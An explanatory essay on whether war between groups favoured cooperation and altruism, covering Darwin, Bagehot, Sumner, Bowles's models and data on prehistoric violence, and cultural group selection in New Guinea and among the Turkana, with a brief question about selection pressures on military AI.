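# War and the evolution of cooperation, from early human groups to military AI

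## Cooperation, war and selection between groups

Biologists, anthropologists, historians and economists have argued that war between groups made people cooperate within their own group. They argue that groups whose members supported one another won more of their fights, so their members, or their customs and institutions, spread at the expense of others. Some versions of the argument concern raids between small bands in prehistory, and others concern the wars in which European rulers built tax offices and standing armies. Critics dispute all of these versions, on factual or logical grounds. A newer version concerns armed forces that compete using artificial intelligence (AI), where the same pressures might shape the AI systems themselves.

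Cooperation here means doing something that benefits one's group but puts oneself at some disadvantage. The term is morally neutral, so it covers soldiers who sack a town together as well as soldiers who hold a line together. Outsiders are people who do not belong to the cooperating group, whether or not the group is at war with them.

### Fighting as a public good

Economists call something a public good when everyone in a group benefits from it, including those who did nothing to provide it. Safety from raiders and territory the group has held are both public goods.

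Suppose ten households keep a common herd and raiders come for it. Each fighter a household sends saves animals worth 20 units, or 2 for each of the ten households. The household that sends the fighter loses 5 through wounds, risk and lost work. If all ten send a fighter, each household gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. If one household keeps its fighter at home, the other nine fighters save 180 units, and that household gains 18 instead of 15 because it loses nothing. A household does better by staying home whatever the others do, because it avoids a loss of 5 and gives up only 2. But if all ten households reason like this, nobody fights and each ends with 0.

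Let *b* be the total amount one fighter saves the group, *n* the number of households and *c* the cost of fighting. The trap exists whenever *b*/*n* < *c* < *b*, because fighting is then worth it for the group but not for the fighter. If *b* and *c* stay fixed, a larger group makes the trap worse because each fighter keeps a smaller share of what he saves.

Experimenters recreate this situation with money. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, two groups of six people compete for portions of a €43.20 bonus. Each person has €2 and can either keep it or pay it into the group's account, which raises the group's portion. All six members share that portion equally whether or not they paid, so those who kept their money always finish €2 ahead of those in their own group who paid. Unlike in the herd example, the groups are competing for a fixed prize, so one group's gain is the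 other's loss, and cooperation within both groups can leave everyone worse off than if nobody had paid.

Other animals face the problem too. *Intergroup encounters in Verreaux's sifakas (Propithecus verreauxi)*, a study of lemurs, treats a defended territory as a public good and concludes that natural selection favours free-riders, which use the territory without taking the risks of defending it. Researchers have reported such problems in several mammals, and they appear to be common among primates. They are less likely in species that breed cooperatively or live in small groups with few members of the dominant sex.

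People still fight for their groups, so something must get them out of the trap at least sometimes. *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* distinguishes a person's own decision to take part from their ability and willingness to make others take part. Private rewards can influence a person's own decision. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, nobody compels men to join small-scale raids, and they often drop out beforehand. Men who take part in a successful raid may gain status or valuables, while the whole group benefits from deterrence and access to territory. Participation is very uneven. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in killing someone, 60% had done so once, a few had done so more than ten times, and one had taken part in killing 16 enemies.

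The rules for sharing plunder matter for the same reason. The review *Intergroup conflict* points out that if everyone gets an equal share, members hold back, which makes the group more likely to lose and may leave all of them worse off. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, men who want to mount a raid promise reluctant members of the community an enticing share of the plunder.

Suppose every fighter in the herd example also receives a private prize worth 4, such as a captured animal or some standing among his neighbours. A fighter among ten now ends with 19, while a man who stays home as the other nine fight still has 18, so fighting is the better choice. A fine of 4 on those who stay home would also make it the better choice, but whoever collects the fine bears that burden alone, while everyone benefits.

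Altruism, in the evolutionary sense, is behaviour that lowers the actor's expected reproduction or payoff and raises that of others. A fighter who turns out without the prize is an altruist, because he ends up 3 units worse off, while one who receives the prize is only cooperating. So even if cooperative groups win wars, war may spread only good arrangements for rewarding fighters and punishing shirkers, rather than altruism.

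### Selection inside groups and between them

Selection on genes or customs requires that they vary, that the differences are passed on by inheritance or copying, and that those differences make some variants do better than others. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin applied these conditions to the mental and moral faculties. He wrote that these faculties vary, that the variations tend to be inherited, and that if the faculties mattered to the success of early humans, natural selection would have advanced them.

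The same list applies within groups and between them. Within-group selection is the spread of traits that do better than their rivals inside one group. Between-group selection is the spread of traits because groups with more of them outlast or displace other groups. The two can have opposite effects on a trait like readiness to fight unpaid. To see how, we can return to the herd example, without prizes or fines, and compare two bands of ten households that differ only in how many fight.

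| | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Households that fight | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gain of a household that fights | 11 | −1 |
| Gain of a household that stays home | 16 | 4 |
| Average gain | 12 | 3 |

In both bands, households that stay home do better by 5 than those that fight, yet band A as a whole does four times as well as band B. Suppose every household starts from a base of 10, leaves descendants in proportion to its total, and raises children who behave as their parents did. The share of fighters then falls from 80% to about 76% in band A and from 20% to about 14% in band B. Across the two bands together, it rises from 50% to about 53%, because band A now supplies 220 of every 350 descendants. If band A then drove band B out of the country, fighters would make up about 76% of everyone left.

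The result depends on the bands being very different at the start. If each had started with five fighting households, the fighters' share would have fallen in both bands and therefore overall. Migration and intermarriage make groups more alike, which weakens selection between them, while the fighters' share within each band keeps falling every generation. A formal condition specifies how different groups must be for altruism to spread, and much of the argument about prehistory is over whether real groups met it.

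Cultural group selection is selection between groups that acts on learned norms and institutions. Differences in customs can survive migration between groups more easily than differences in genes. A woman who marries into a band brings her genes with her, but she can learn the band's rules, and her neighbours may insist that she does. Two peoples can therefore exchange members for centuries and still differ sharply in how they share meat or treat deserters.

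### Replacement, imposition and imitation

War can change what groups are like in three ways. In replacement, the losers die, or scatter and fail to raise children, and the winners' descendants fill the land, so both genes and customs can spread. In imposition, the losers live on under the victors and adopt their laws, religion or way of organising an army. Customs can spread this way even if genes do not. If the victors absorb the losers, the genetic difference that selection worked on may even shrink while the institutions stay intact. In imitation, a group that fears its neighbours copies whatever seems to make them strong.

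Replacement and imposition require one group to defeat another, but imitation requires only a threat. Imitation also fits the definition of between-group selection poorly, because a practice can spread from one people to the next without any group disappearing or being displaced. Imitators can also copy the wrong thing, since a rival's weapons are easy to see but the discipline that makes them effective is much harder to learn from across a border.

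Walter Bagehot, an English journalist and editor of *The Economist*, described all three in *Physics and Politics* (1872). Conquering nations, he wrote, massacred many of the people they beat, enslaved the surviving men and married the women. Many of the advantages that made a nation strong could also be "imparted to subjugated races, or imitated by competing races". He thought even the armed truce that passed for peace improved nations, because they competed in training. The spread of an institution through a warlike region does not by itself show which of the three was at work.

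### Three early statements

Darwin argued that when two otherwise equal tribes compete, the one with more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members will conquer the other. But he saw that this does not explain how such people became common within a tribe. The man ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", and the bravest would on average die in larger numbers than the rest. Darwin suggested that people learn to help others because help is usually returned, and that the love of praise and dread of blame are a stronger motive. He wrote that high morality gives a man and his children little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes, "and this would be natural selection".

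The second edition (1874) adds a case in which war has the opposite effect inside a nation: conscription takes the fittest young men, exposes them to early death and keeps them from marrying, while the weaker stay home and have families. Darwin counted morality as one element in a tribe's success, gave great weight to tools and skills, and admitted that it was very hard to say why one tribe had risen and another had not. The weak point in his argument is that it takes the "never-ceasing wars of savages" for granted. Whether early humans fought that much is a question for archaeologists.

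Bagehot began publishing his essays in 1867, so Darwin could cite him on the military value of obedience. Bagehot made a broader claim than Darwin, writing that the strongest nations tend to prevail and that "in certain marked peculiarities the strongest tend to be the best". His main example was cohesion. He argued that civilisation began as a military advantage, because the first tribes to accept any law, however bad, could act together and beat tribes that could not.

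He then asked how far excellence in war is "a criterion of other excellence". He thought war nourishes what he called the preliminary virtues, including valour, veracity, obedience and discipline, but not humanity, charity or a regard for the rights of others. He blamed the warlike origin of early civilisation for its indifference to human pain. He also counted slavery among the early military advantages, because slaves gave their owners the leisure to think about strategy. Still, he concluded that most warlike qualities tend to have mainly good effects. Much of his evidence is a story about superior and inferior races that historians no longer accept, and *Physics and Politics* contains no measure of a nation's goodness, so readers cannot check the claim against the record of who won.

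William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Folkways* (1906) that war between groups produces cooperation within them. He described early society as small groups scattered over a territory. People lived in peace and order within their own "we-group", or in-group, while their relation to all others, the out-groups, was war and plunder unless an agreement had modified it. He called the two relations "correlative". In his account, war creates peace inside the group, because quarrels would weaken it, and produces government and law for the same reason. The nearer and stronger the neighbours, the fiercer the warfare and the stricter the discipline at home. Virtue in such a group "consists in killing, plundering, and enslaving outsiders". Loyalty to the group and contempt for outsiders grow together, along with what he called ethnocentrism, the habit of placing one's own group at the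 centre and rating all others by it.

Sumner's account involves very little selection. Members of a group cooperate because they are in danger, so no group has to lose, die out or copy another. Such cooperation might fade once the danger passed, whereas a trait that had spread by selection would be more likely to last.

The loyalty and hostility that he claimed go together also need to be considered separately, because a person can fight hard for a group and feel little about the enemy. The combination of altruism toward one's own group and hostility toward other groups is now called parochial altruism. Experimental games often make the two motives hard to tell apart. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, for example, players in groups of three can put money into a pool that benefits everyone in their own group and harms everyone in the other, so a contribution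 alone does not show whether the player meant to help or to hurt. *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* describes a game in which the effect on the other group is a separate quantity, so experimenters can vary it and see whether contributions change.

### The questions that follow

Did war favour cooperation, and if so, did it spread altruism or institutions that rewarded cooperation? The answer may differ between prehistoric bands, ancient empires and modern states. Sumner thought cooperation stopped at the edge of the group, but victors have often had to decide what to do with large numbers of defeated people, and sparing them could be useful.

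The conditions for selection may also hold for AI systems. These systems differ from one another, developers copy what works, and armed forces keep some and drop others. Would military competition favour reliability, obedience, a capacity to work together, or a willingness to harm?

Selection between groups would track moral truth if it spread moral beliefs because they are true, or at least tended to spread the true ones. If courage spread because brave armies win, that alone is no reason to think courage is good. The belief that strangers may be enslaved could have spread in the same way. Some philosophers go further and claim, in what they call debunking arguments, that a belief loses its support once its origin is explained without reference to its truth. Bagehot hoped that winning and goodness overlap, at least for the plainer virtues. Such an overlap would count as tracking only if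 something connected the two, so that the better belief won more often than it would by chance.

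## Whether prehistoric fighting favoured altruists

Darwin thought that victories over other tribes could spread courage even though the bravest men die young, but he had no way to check whether the victories would outweigh the deaths. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles tried to work this out. They first simulated a population in which readiness to fight could evolve. Bowles then derived a formula for the largest sacrifice that war could support and applied it to data from hunter-gatherers. Both studies concern genes. Bowles claims only that altruism is harder to explain if it has to pass from parent to child, not that genes matter more than learning here.

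### A simulated population

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) gave every simulated person two genes, which combine to produce four types of people. One gene determines whether a person is an altruist, and the other determines whether they are parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant of them.

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Pays for the group's public good and fights its wars | Pays for the public good, trades with outsiders, does not fight |
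| Non-altruist | Hostile to outsiders but will not risk death fighting them | Trades with outsiders, pays for nothing, does not fight |

An altruist gives up 0.01 in payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. A tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of another group when the two groups meet peacefully. People have children in proportion to their payoffs. Within any group, tolerant non-altruists therefore have the most children. Parochial altruists have fewer because they contribute to the public good, miss the gains from trading with other groups, and may die in battle.

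There are 20 groups of 26 adults. Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. Each group meets another. The more parochial people there are on either side, the likelier the meeting is to turn hostile. Two groups that are each 80% tolerant quarrel 36% of the time.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other are parochial altruists, they go to war one time in five. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
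3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the side with more fighters wins, a further share of the losing group dies, fighters and non-fighters alike. That share is 2.5 times the difference in step 2, so half the group in this example. Otherwise the war is a draw and only fighters die.
4. Children of couples in the winning group take the places of the dead on both sides, which means that some of them settle on the losers' land.
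5. The altruists pay for the public good, people pair off at random and have children, the parents die, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

The number of losers who die depends only on how uneven the sides were. At a difference of 40 percentage points, nobody in the losing group survives. At smaller differences, the survivors live on among the winners' children. The winners take no slaves or tribute. Choi and Bowles also tried a version in which the winning fighters kill fewer people and have children with the survivors, and parochial altruists did even better.

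Over long runs, the population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the warlike one, about 85% of people carry the altruist gene, and about 85% carry the parochial gene. Two-thirds are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. In the peaceful one, most people are tolerant non-altruists, only 4% are parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings are hostile. Altruism and hostility each die out without the other. The population stays in one condition for a long time before switching to the other by chance, and the switch sometimes takes fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

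Parochial altruists survive because wars break out mainly between groups that have many of them and groups that have few, so the land they win goes mostly to other parochial altruists. War is therefore most frequent when they make up 40 to 70% of the population, because above that range groups are too evenly matched to risk it. In the warlike condition, 3.6% of people die in war each generation, less than a third of the figure Bowles earlier estimated for real hunter-gatherers. The result therefore does not depend on an implausible amount of killing.

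The model depends on groups staying small and fairly separate, because larger groups or more migration make groups more alike, which reduces the number of parochial altruists. Killing more of the losers increases their number. Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found the two genes the model assumes. To illustrate the behaviour they want to explain, they cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group, and punished an outsider more heavily than an insider for being ungenerous to one of their own. People could have learned to behave that way, and Choi and Bowles accept that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

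### The largest sacrifice war could support

*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) replaced the simulation with a formula. It assumes that in each generation a group has a probability *k* of fighting a decisive war. The loser disappears, and the winner takes its land and doubles in size. A group with more altruists is likelier to win, and λ measures how steeply its chances rise with their share. With λ = 2, a group that has 10 percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about 60% of the time. A group's expected size therefore rises with its share of altruists at a rate of 2*k*λ, where *k* is the chance of a war, 2 is the difference between doubling and disappearing, and λ is the improvement in the chance of winning.

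An altruist pays a cost *c*, measured in expected children as a fraction of the average. But the altruist is also one of the *n* people in the group whose odds have improved, so 1/*n* of the benefit comes back, and the net loss is *c* − 2*k*λ/*n*. Selection inside the group works against altruism at that rate, while selection between groups works for it at the rate 2*k*λ. How much each counts depends on where the genetic variation lies. Let *F* be the share of it that lies between groups. *F* is 0 when all groups have the same mix of genes, and 1 when the members of each group are identical and only the groups differ, as could happen with copies of AI systems. Altruism spreads if

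2*k*λ × *F*/(1 − *F*) > *c* − 2*k*λ/*n*

and the largest cost at which it can still spread is therefore

*c*\* = 2*k*λ {*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*}.

Most fighting between hunter-gatherers probably killed a few people at a time, so Bowles converts ordinary war deaths into an equivalent number of decisive wars. Half the groups in such wars lose, so *k* is twice the share of deaths due to war.

His best data come from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where geneticists and ethnographers have studied hunter-gatherers who live close together. Genetic differences among seven groups there give *F* = 0.040. Among the Murngin, war caused 0.207 of deaths, so *k* is 0.414 and, with λ = 2, 2*k*λ is 1.656. *F*/(1 − *F*) is 0.042, and 1/*n* for a group of 26 is 0.038. Multiplying their sum, 0.080, by 1.656 gives a *c*\* of 0.133, so an altruist could give up 13% of expected children and altruism would still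 spread. Among the less warlike Anbara, the same calculation gives 0.029.

| | Murngin | Tiwi | Anbara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths due to war | 0.207 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| *k* | 0.414 | 0.200 | 0.090 |
| *c*\* in groups of 26 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| *c*\* in very large groups | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.015 |

Even the Anbara figure is large by evolutionary standards. Bowles calculates that, without war, a fitness loss of 0.03 would cut altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations.

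The last row bears on what counts as altruism, because in very large groups the term 1/*n* vanishes, and so does the benefit that returns to the altruist. For the Murngin, that benefit accounts for 0.064 of the 0.133. Someone in a group of 26 who bears a cost of 0.064 or less gets it all back through the group's better odds, and so is cooperating without being an altruist in the evolutionary sense.

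To illustrate such costs, Bowles gives the example of a fighter who dies with everyone else if his group loses. If it wins, he has a 20% chance of having died, while those who hung back all live. His extra risk is 0.2 times the share of deaths due to war, or 0.028 when that share is 14%. With λ = 2, he is an altruist only if his group has more than 40 members, because in a smaller one his own gain from the group's better odds of winning outweighs the extra risk. That risk and *c*\* both rise in proportion to war deaths, so the frequency of war affects how fast his type spreads or declines, but not whether it spreads. That depends on *F*, λ and the size of the group. In very large groups, *F* has to exceed about 0.024 if λ is 2, or about 0.048 if λ is 1. Arnhem Land's *F* is well above the first threshold but below the second. Bowles concedes that there is no way to estimate λ for hunter-gatherers.

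So the amount of war matters most for sacrifices that people also make in peacetime, such as sharing food. Bowles counts these too, because they can make a group healthier or larger, and so harder to defeat.

### How many people died in war

Bowles reviewed 34 archaeological and ethnographic sources and obtained 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of the share of deaths caused by war. He excluded farmers, herders and mounted hunters, as well as burial sites with fewer than ten skeletons. The average was 14% in each set.

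The estimates range from 0 at Gobero in Niger to 46% at Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Nubia, though the figure for a nearby site is only 3%. Eight of the 15 archaeological figures are 8% or lower, and the overall mean drops to about 11% if Jebel Sahaba is left out. Most of the sites are also not very old. The four Californian entries and the one from British Columbia all fall within the past 5,500 years, whereas the period Bowles is studying is mainly the Late Pleistocene, which ended around 10,000 years ago.

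He discusses several sources of error. Many mobile foragers left their dead unburied, so cemeteries are an unrepresentative sample, and archaeologists may be more likely to publish a skeleton if it contains an arrowhead. Those biases could make war look too common, but others could make it look too rare. US Army surgeons who treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century found that fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone. A museum collection from California holds parts of 2,185 prehistoric people, but more than 90% of their bones are missing, along with an unknown number of wounds.

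Some critics think the errors mostly exaggerate the violence. Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, disputes that deadly violence between groups was common enough to select for either aggression towards outsiders or cooperation within the group. He criticises a set of cases that the psychologist Steven Pinker had made famous. According to a blog essay, *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, he rejects several of them because they are single violent deaths, duplicates, or sites so unusual that they distort the average. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson also points out that a later study put killings of every kind at about 2% of deaths in Old World Palaeolithic and early American populations, compared with the commonly cited 15 to 25%.

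Many of the killings may not have been war. Our World in Data's *Data review* notes that skeletal and ethnographic studies often cannot establish whether the killer belonged to the victim's own group. In *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined this question using ethnographies of 21 mobile hunter-gatherer societies, which describe 148 killings. Lone individuals committed more than half of them. Almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, disputes between families, executions within the group, or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. A sympathetic review on the website Peaceful Societies reports that in about half of the societies, all the lethal events involved only single individuals.

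In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that he had never claimed, as they said he had, that war was prevalent among such bands or pervasive in human evolution. He had instead asked whether there was enough fighting to affect evolution, assuming that cooperative groups tend to win. A society could have more murders than war deaths and still lose 5% of its people to war.

The anthropologist Luke Glowacki gives a more damaging reply in *The controversial origins of war and peace* (2024), which re-examines the ethnographies that Fry and Söderberg used. Fry and Söderberg counted only killings that a text described specifically, so a society whose ethnographer wrote about war in general terms, without listing victims, was recorded as having no war deaths. This happened with the Yukaghir of Siberia, although the source describes night watches against raids and an attack that killed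 a watchman and the sleeping warriors. It also happened with the Andaman Islanders, although the source describes dawn attacks on sleeping camps. Some other societies in the sample lived under states or beside much stronger farmers, so they are a poor guide to a world of hunter-gatherers. Even in this sample, 34% of the 148 killings took place between groups. Adding 13 cases that Fry and Söderberg excluded raises the figure to 43%, and a reanalysis by another anthropologist, Raymond Hames, puts it at about 51%.

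With the Arnhem Land settings and groups of 26, *c*\* is about 0.64 times the share of deaths due to war. Bowles's average of 14% therefore gives a *c*\* of about 0.09. If only a third to a half of those deaths came from fights between groups, as in the forager sample, war would account for 5 to 7% of deaths and *c*\* would be 0.03 to 0.05. This correction is crude because the samples cover different peoples and periods. If killings made up 2% of deaths, *c*\* would be only 0.013, even if every killing was an act of war. On Ferguson's numbers, war could still have favoured small sacrifices, but it could hardly have supported the large sacrifices that Bowles had in mind.

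### How old war is

All of this assumes that people fought in groups during the Pleistocene. Anthropologists who think war is recent say that no unambiguous evidence of it predates about 10,000 to 14,000 years ago, and that it began with settled life, hierarchy and stores worth stealing. The earliest good evidence does come from around then. The cemetery at Jebel Sahaba is more than 13,000 years old. Of at least 61 people buried there, 41 have injuries, some healed and some not, and the archaeologists who re-examined them suspect repeated raids or ambushes. At Nataruk in Kenya, around 10,000 years ago, ten of 12 well-preserved skeletons have lethal injuries, and several people appear to have been bound.

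Glowacki answers that hardly any older skeletons are complete enough to check. The African remains from the previous 200,000 years are mostly isolated teeth and fragments. Nobody takes the lack of skeletal evidence for deaths in childbirth to mean that women did not die that way. A raid on a lone victim would also leave the same traces as a murder. He makes a good case that the missing evidence proves nothing, but it also leaves Bowles without a death rate for most of the period. Researchers have found 61 skeletons with injuries from before the height of the last ice age, and Glowacki roughly estimates that 20 to 30 of those people were hurt in fights between groups, if the proportions from the forager sample held then. Some of the injuries may have been accidental, which would make the estimate too high.

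Bowles relies on indirect evidence for the older period. The human population barely grew between 120,000 and 20,000 years ago, although foragers at peace can increase by more than 2% a year. Constant fighting would help explain the difference, but so would disease or famine. He also argues that the unstable climate of the time caused shortages and migrations, which led to conflict. The link between scarcity and war is less certain than he implies. Glowacki describes a study of 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley that found more injuries from violence among the sparse Pleistocene population than among the denser one that came later.

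Evidence from other apes is inconclusive. Chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbours. Bonobo groups have aggressive encounters, but no killings between them have been recorded, and they sometimes share food with each other. Humans are equally related to both species, and the common ancestor, which lived 6 to 9 million years ago, may have resembled neither. Recent hunter-gatherers are more informative. In most surveys, a large majority of these societies had war at least occasionally, and many of the exceptions lived next to powerful farmers or under a state. Glowacki concludes that small-scale war is older than farming but probably consisted of occasional ambushes with one or two victims.

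He adds that war can matter to evolution without killing many people, just as rare attacks by predators can shape a species. Bowles's formula supports this claim for the risks of fighting, because the frequency of war cancels out there, but not for sacrifices in peacetime.

### Fighters who gain by fighting

Bowles assumes that fighters get nothing in peacetime for having fought. That assumption is easier to test than the Pleistocene death rate, and it may well be false. Glowacki and Wrangham (2013), in *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare*, looked at ten hunter-gatherer and ten farming societies in which nobody could order men to fight. They counted the kinds of benefit that ethnographers mentioned for warriors, such as captured livestock, trophies, titles, a better marriage or higher status, and compared the count with the rate of death in war. Status was the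 most common benefit, mentioned in 14 of the 20 societies. Warriors captured women in seven.

Societies with more kinds of reward tended to have more war deaths, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The Semai of Malaysia had no rewards and no war deaths, while the Piegan of North America had six kinds and lost 1,000 people per 100,000 each year. But the Yurok of California lost 240 per 100,000 with no recorded rewards, and among the farming societies alone the correlation was close to zero. The number of kinds of reward is also a poor measure of their value, because a special name counts as much as a wife. And the cause could run the other way, if people who are often at war learn to honour those who fight.

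Even without the correlation, however, the study is a problem for Bowles's argument. It includes his most favourable case, the Murngin, whose warriors could gain status, spiritual power and captured women. Tiwi warriors had better prospects of marrying and finding allies. If such rewards were worth at least as much as the risk, *c* was zero or negative and these men were not altruists. In that case, war may have selected for men who sought status and judged danger well. Glowacki and Wrangham found no mention of overt self-sacrifice for others in their sources on non-militarised societies. Raiders in these societies usually attacked only when surprise or numbers gave them a large advantage, although their victims sometimes killed or wounded some of them.

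They raise further objections to selection between groups. Chimpanzee communities are about as hostile to each other and as genetically different as human groups are, so the theory has to explain why only humans became self-sacrificing. Captured women and children bring the enemy's genes into the winning group, which lowers *F*. The theory also does little to explain why young men, particularly those with poor prospects of marriage, do so much of the fighting.

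In Choi and Bowles's second version of the simulation, parochial altruists did better when the winning fighters had children with the survivors, because those children were the fighters' own. This seems to answer the point about captives, but having children is a private reward for fighting, so the result fits Glowacki and Wrangham's account at least as well.

Rewards do not fully remove the need for altruism. As with fines, somebody has to make a sacrifice to provide them, by holding the celebration or letting a daughter marry a poor man with a good war record. Rewards can also be too small to make up for the risk of fighting, in which case altruism would have to account for the rest. Glowacki and Wrangham accept that rewards, fear of punishment and parochial altruism could all motivate the same warrior. The ethnographies do not record how many extra children the rewards led to, so nobody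 can yet say how much of *c* they left uncovered.

### Trade, marriage and peace

Early groups also had peaceful contact with one another. Glowacki's review cites evidence that people moved stone over long distances about 300,000 years ago and traded eggshell beads across 3,000 kilometres of Africa from about 50,000 years ago. Recent hunter-gatherers married into neighbouring groups and had ways of ending feuds. In the Andaman Islands, where war could be fierce, former enemies met at a ceremony, wept together, exchanged weapons and gifts, and camped side by side for several days.

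Such contact could itself have been a selective force. People who could approach strangers without a fight had access to tools, information, allies and partners that others lacked. Glowacki cites Anne Pisor and Martin Surbeck (2019), among others, on what enabled males who were strangers to mix peacefully, which bonobos and humans can do and chimpanzees cannot. He thinks war and peaceful contact both shaped human evolution. If so, a person who could switch between them according to the neighbours' behaviour would have done better than one who was always hostile. Choi and Bowles's simulation does not include people who can switch, since its parochial people stay parochial for life.

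Choi and Bowles's simulation includes gains from trade, but only as gains to tolerant individuals. The size of each group is fixed unless it takes land in a war, so a group of tolerant altruists that shared food and traded well could not outgrow its neighbours or send out settlers, however prosperous it became. Choi and Bowles chose this restriction to isolate the effect of war, and it makes it harder for altruists to succeed in general. But it also means that groups can benefit from altruism only through war, so the finding that altruism dies out without hostility partly results from this restriction. A fair comparison would let peaceful groups grow as well.

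Marriage between groups lowers *F*. The estimates from Arnhem Land already include the effects of any such marriage there, and Bowles's other samples of hunter-gatherers mostly show larger differences, with a median *F* of 0.075 between peoples who speak different languages. Nobody knows whether Pleistocene neighbours were as distinct. If they married each other more freely, as wide trade networks might suggest, *F* could have been below the 0.024 that Bowles's fighter needs in a large group.

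Bowles does not claim to have ruled any of this out. He writes that evidence that war *may* have contributed to altruism "does not mean that it did". He shows only that if groups were as distinct as these, and altruists helped to win wars, selection could have favoured altruism. He expects the argument to apply more strongly to learned behaviour, because neighbouring groups differ much more in their customs than in their genes.

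## Whether conquest spread the institutions of large societies

Bowles's formula concerns bands of a few dozen people, but most people now live in states with millions of members, nearly all strangers to one another. Supporters of cultural group selection argue that war also produced these states, by spreading customs and institutions instead of genes, and that this could take much less killing than spreading genes would.

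### Why customs need less killing than genes

*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons why differences in customs survive migration better than genetic differences do. Newcomers tend to copy the majority, and their neighbours may punish them if they don't. People use dialect and similar markers to decide whom to imitate. Complicated institutions are hard to copy from outside, because even the people who run them often understand only their own part.

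Punishment matters most here because it can keep almost any custom in place, even a harmful one, if it burdens the punisher little and the offender heavily. In the herd example, everyone fights in a band that fines shirkers heavily enough, nobody fights in a band with no fine, and both arrangements are stable. Competition between the bands then only has to favour one stable arrangement over another, whereas in the genetic models it has to make up for a steady loss of altruists inside each band.

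For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya about 49 norms. Between 8.7% and 21.5% of the variation in their answers lay between one people and another. The largest genetic difference in a study they cite of 27 neighbouring peoples in the Congo was 0.2%. They also note that critics consider one of Bowles's higher genetic estimates inflated. In Bowles's formula, raising *F* from 0.04 to 0.20 makes *F*/(1 − *F*) six times as large. In a very large group, the same sacrifice could therefore spread with a sixth as much war, provided those who make it lose imitators rather than children.

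A people can also lose its institutions while most of its members survive. The Comanche enslaved captives, and within a generation or two the captives or their children had become Comanche. Richerson and colleagues also count imitating more successful groups, and migrating to them, as cultural group selection, but a custom that spread in either of these ways is not evidence that conquest spread institutions.

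### Clans in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used ethnographies of New Guinea to estimate how fast customs could spread as groups broke up. Peter Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. He builds mathematical models of history and is the best-known advocate of the view that war created large societies. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans ceased to exist in each 25-year generation. Across several peoples, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, however, cites the same study for a rate of 10%. A clan typically ended when it lost a war and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. Even so, by one estimate, 35% of Mae Enga men died from war.

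Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a custom that helped groups survive could spread to most groups in a region in 500 to 1,000 years. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. If clans with the custom never break up, a sixth of the clans without it do so each generation, and all the survivors are equally likely to fill the gaps, the custom takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10% of clans to 90%. If only a tenth of the clans without it break up each generation, it takes about 1,040 years. These rates are fast enough to matter over the 10,000 years since farming began, but too slow to explain a change within a century. Real customs would spread more slowly than in this calculation, because clans also lose wars for reasons unrelated to their customs.

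The estimate also requires clans to differ in their customs, and clans of the same people may have differed little. In Kenya, Handley and Mathew found that differences between clans or territorial sections of the same people accounted for at most 5.8% of the variation in norms. If New Guinea was similar, a clan could break up and its members move in with relatives without much change in anyone's customs.

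Turchin uses a related point to answer the common objection that New Guinea had farming almost as early as the Middle East did, and constant war, yet produced no states. He replies that the wars were between clans and whole peoples rarely disappeared, which is why the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Mountains and forest kept the fighting local. Commenters on his post suggested other explanations, including a small population and root crops, which rulers may find harder to tax than stored grain. Turchin's answer is plausible, but it narrows his theory, because war now matters only when whole peoples lose their institutions, however many people are killed.

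### Raiding parties without a state

Punishing people is a burden too, so a custom of punishment itself needs an explanation. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) studied punishment among the Turkana, who have no central authority but raid neighbouring peoples in parties that average 315 men. The researchers examined 88 recent raids and found that the men who took part were not relatives or everyday companions. Some deserted or hung back in the fighting, and their communities punished them, sometimes with a collective beating.

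Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, examined why Turkana men punish cowardice in raids. A raider runs about a 1% risk of death. If he acts cowardly, his age-mates are responsible for beating or fining him. These are men born within four to seven years of one another who herd and raid together. Mathew told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man's cowardice. They disapproved of the warrior more if he let it pass than if he punished it appropriately. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man, and they were more likely to think a punishment wrong if he acted without consulting others. Mathew found no reports of anyone being punished for failing to punish. Disapproval may be enough to make men punish cowards, but responses to stories cannot establish that.

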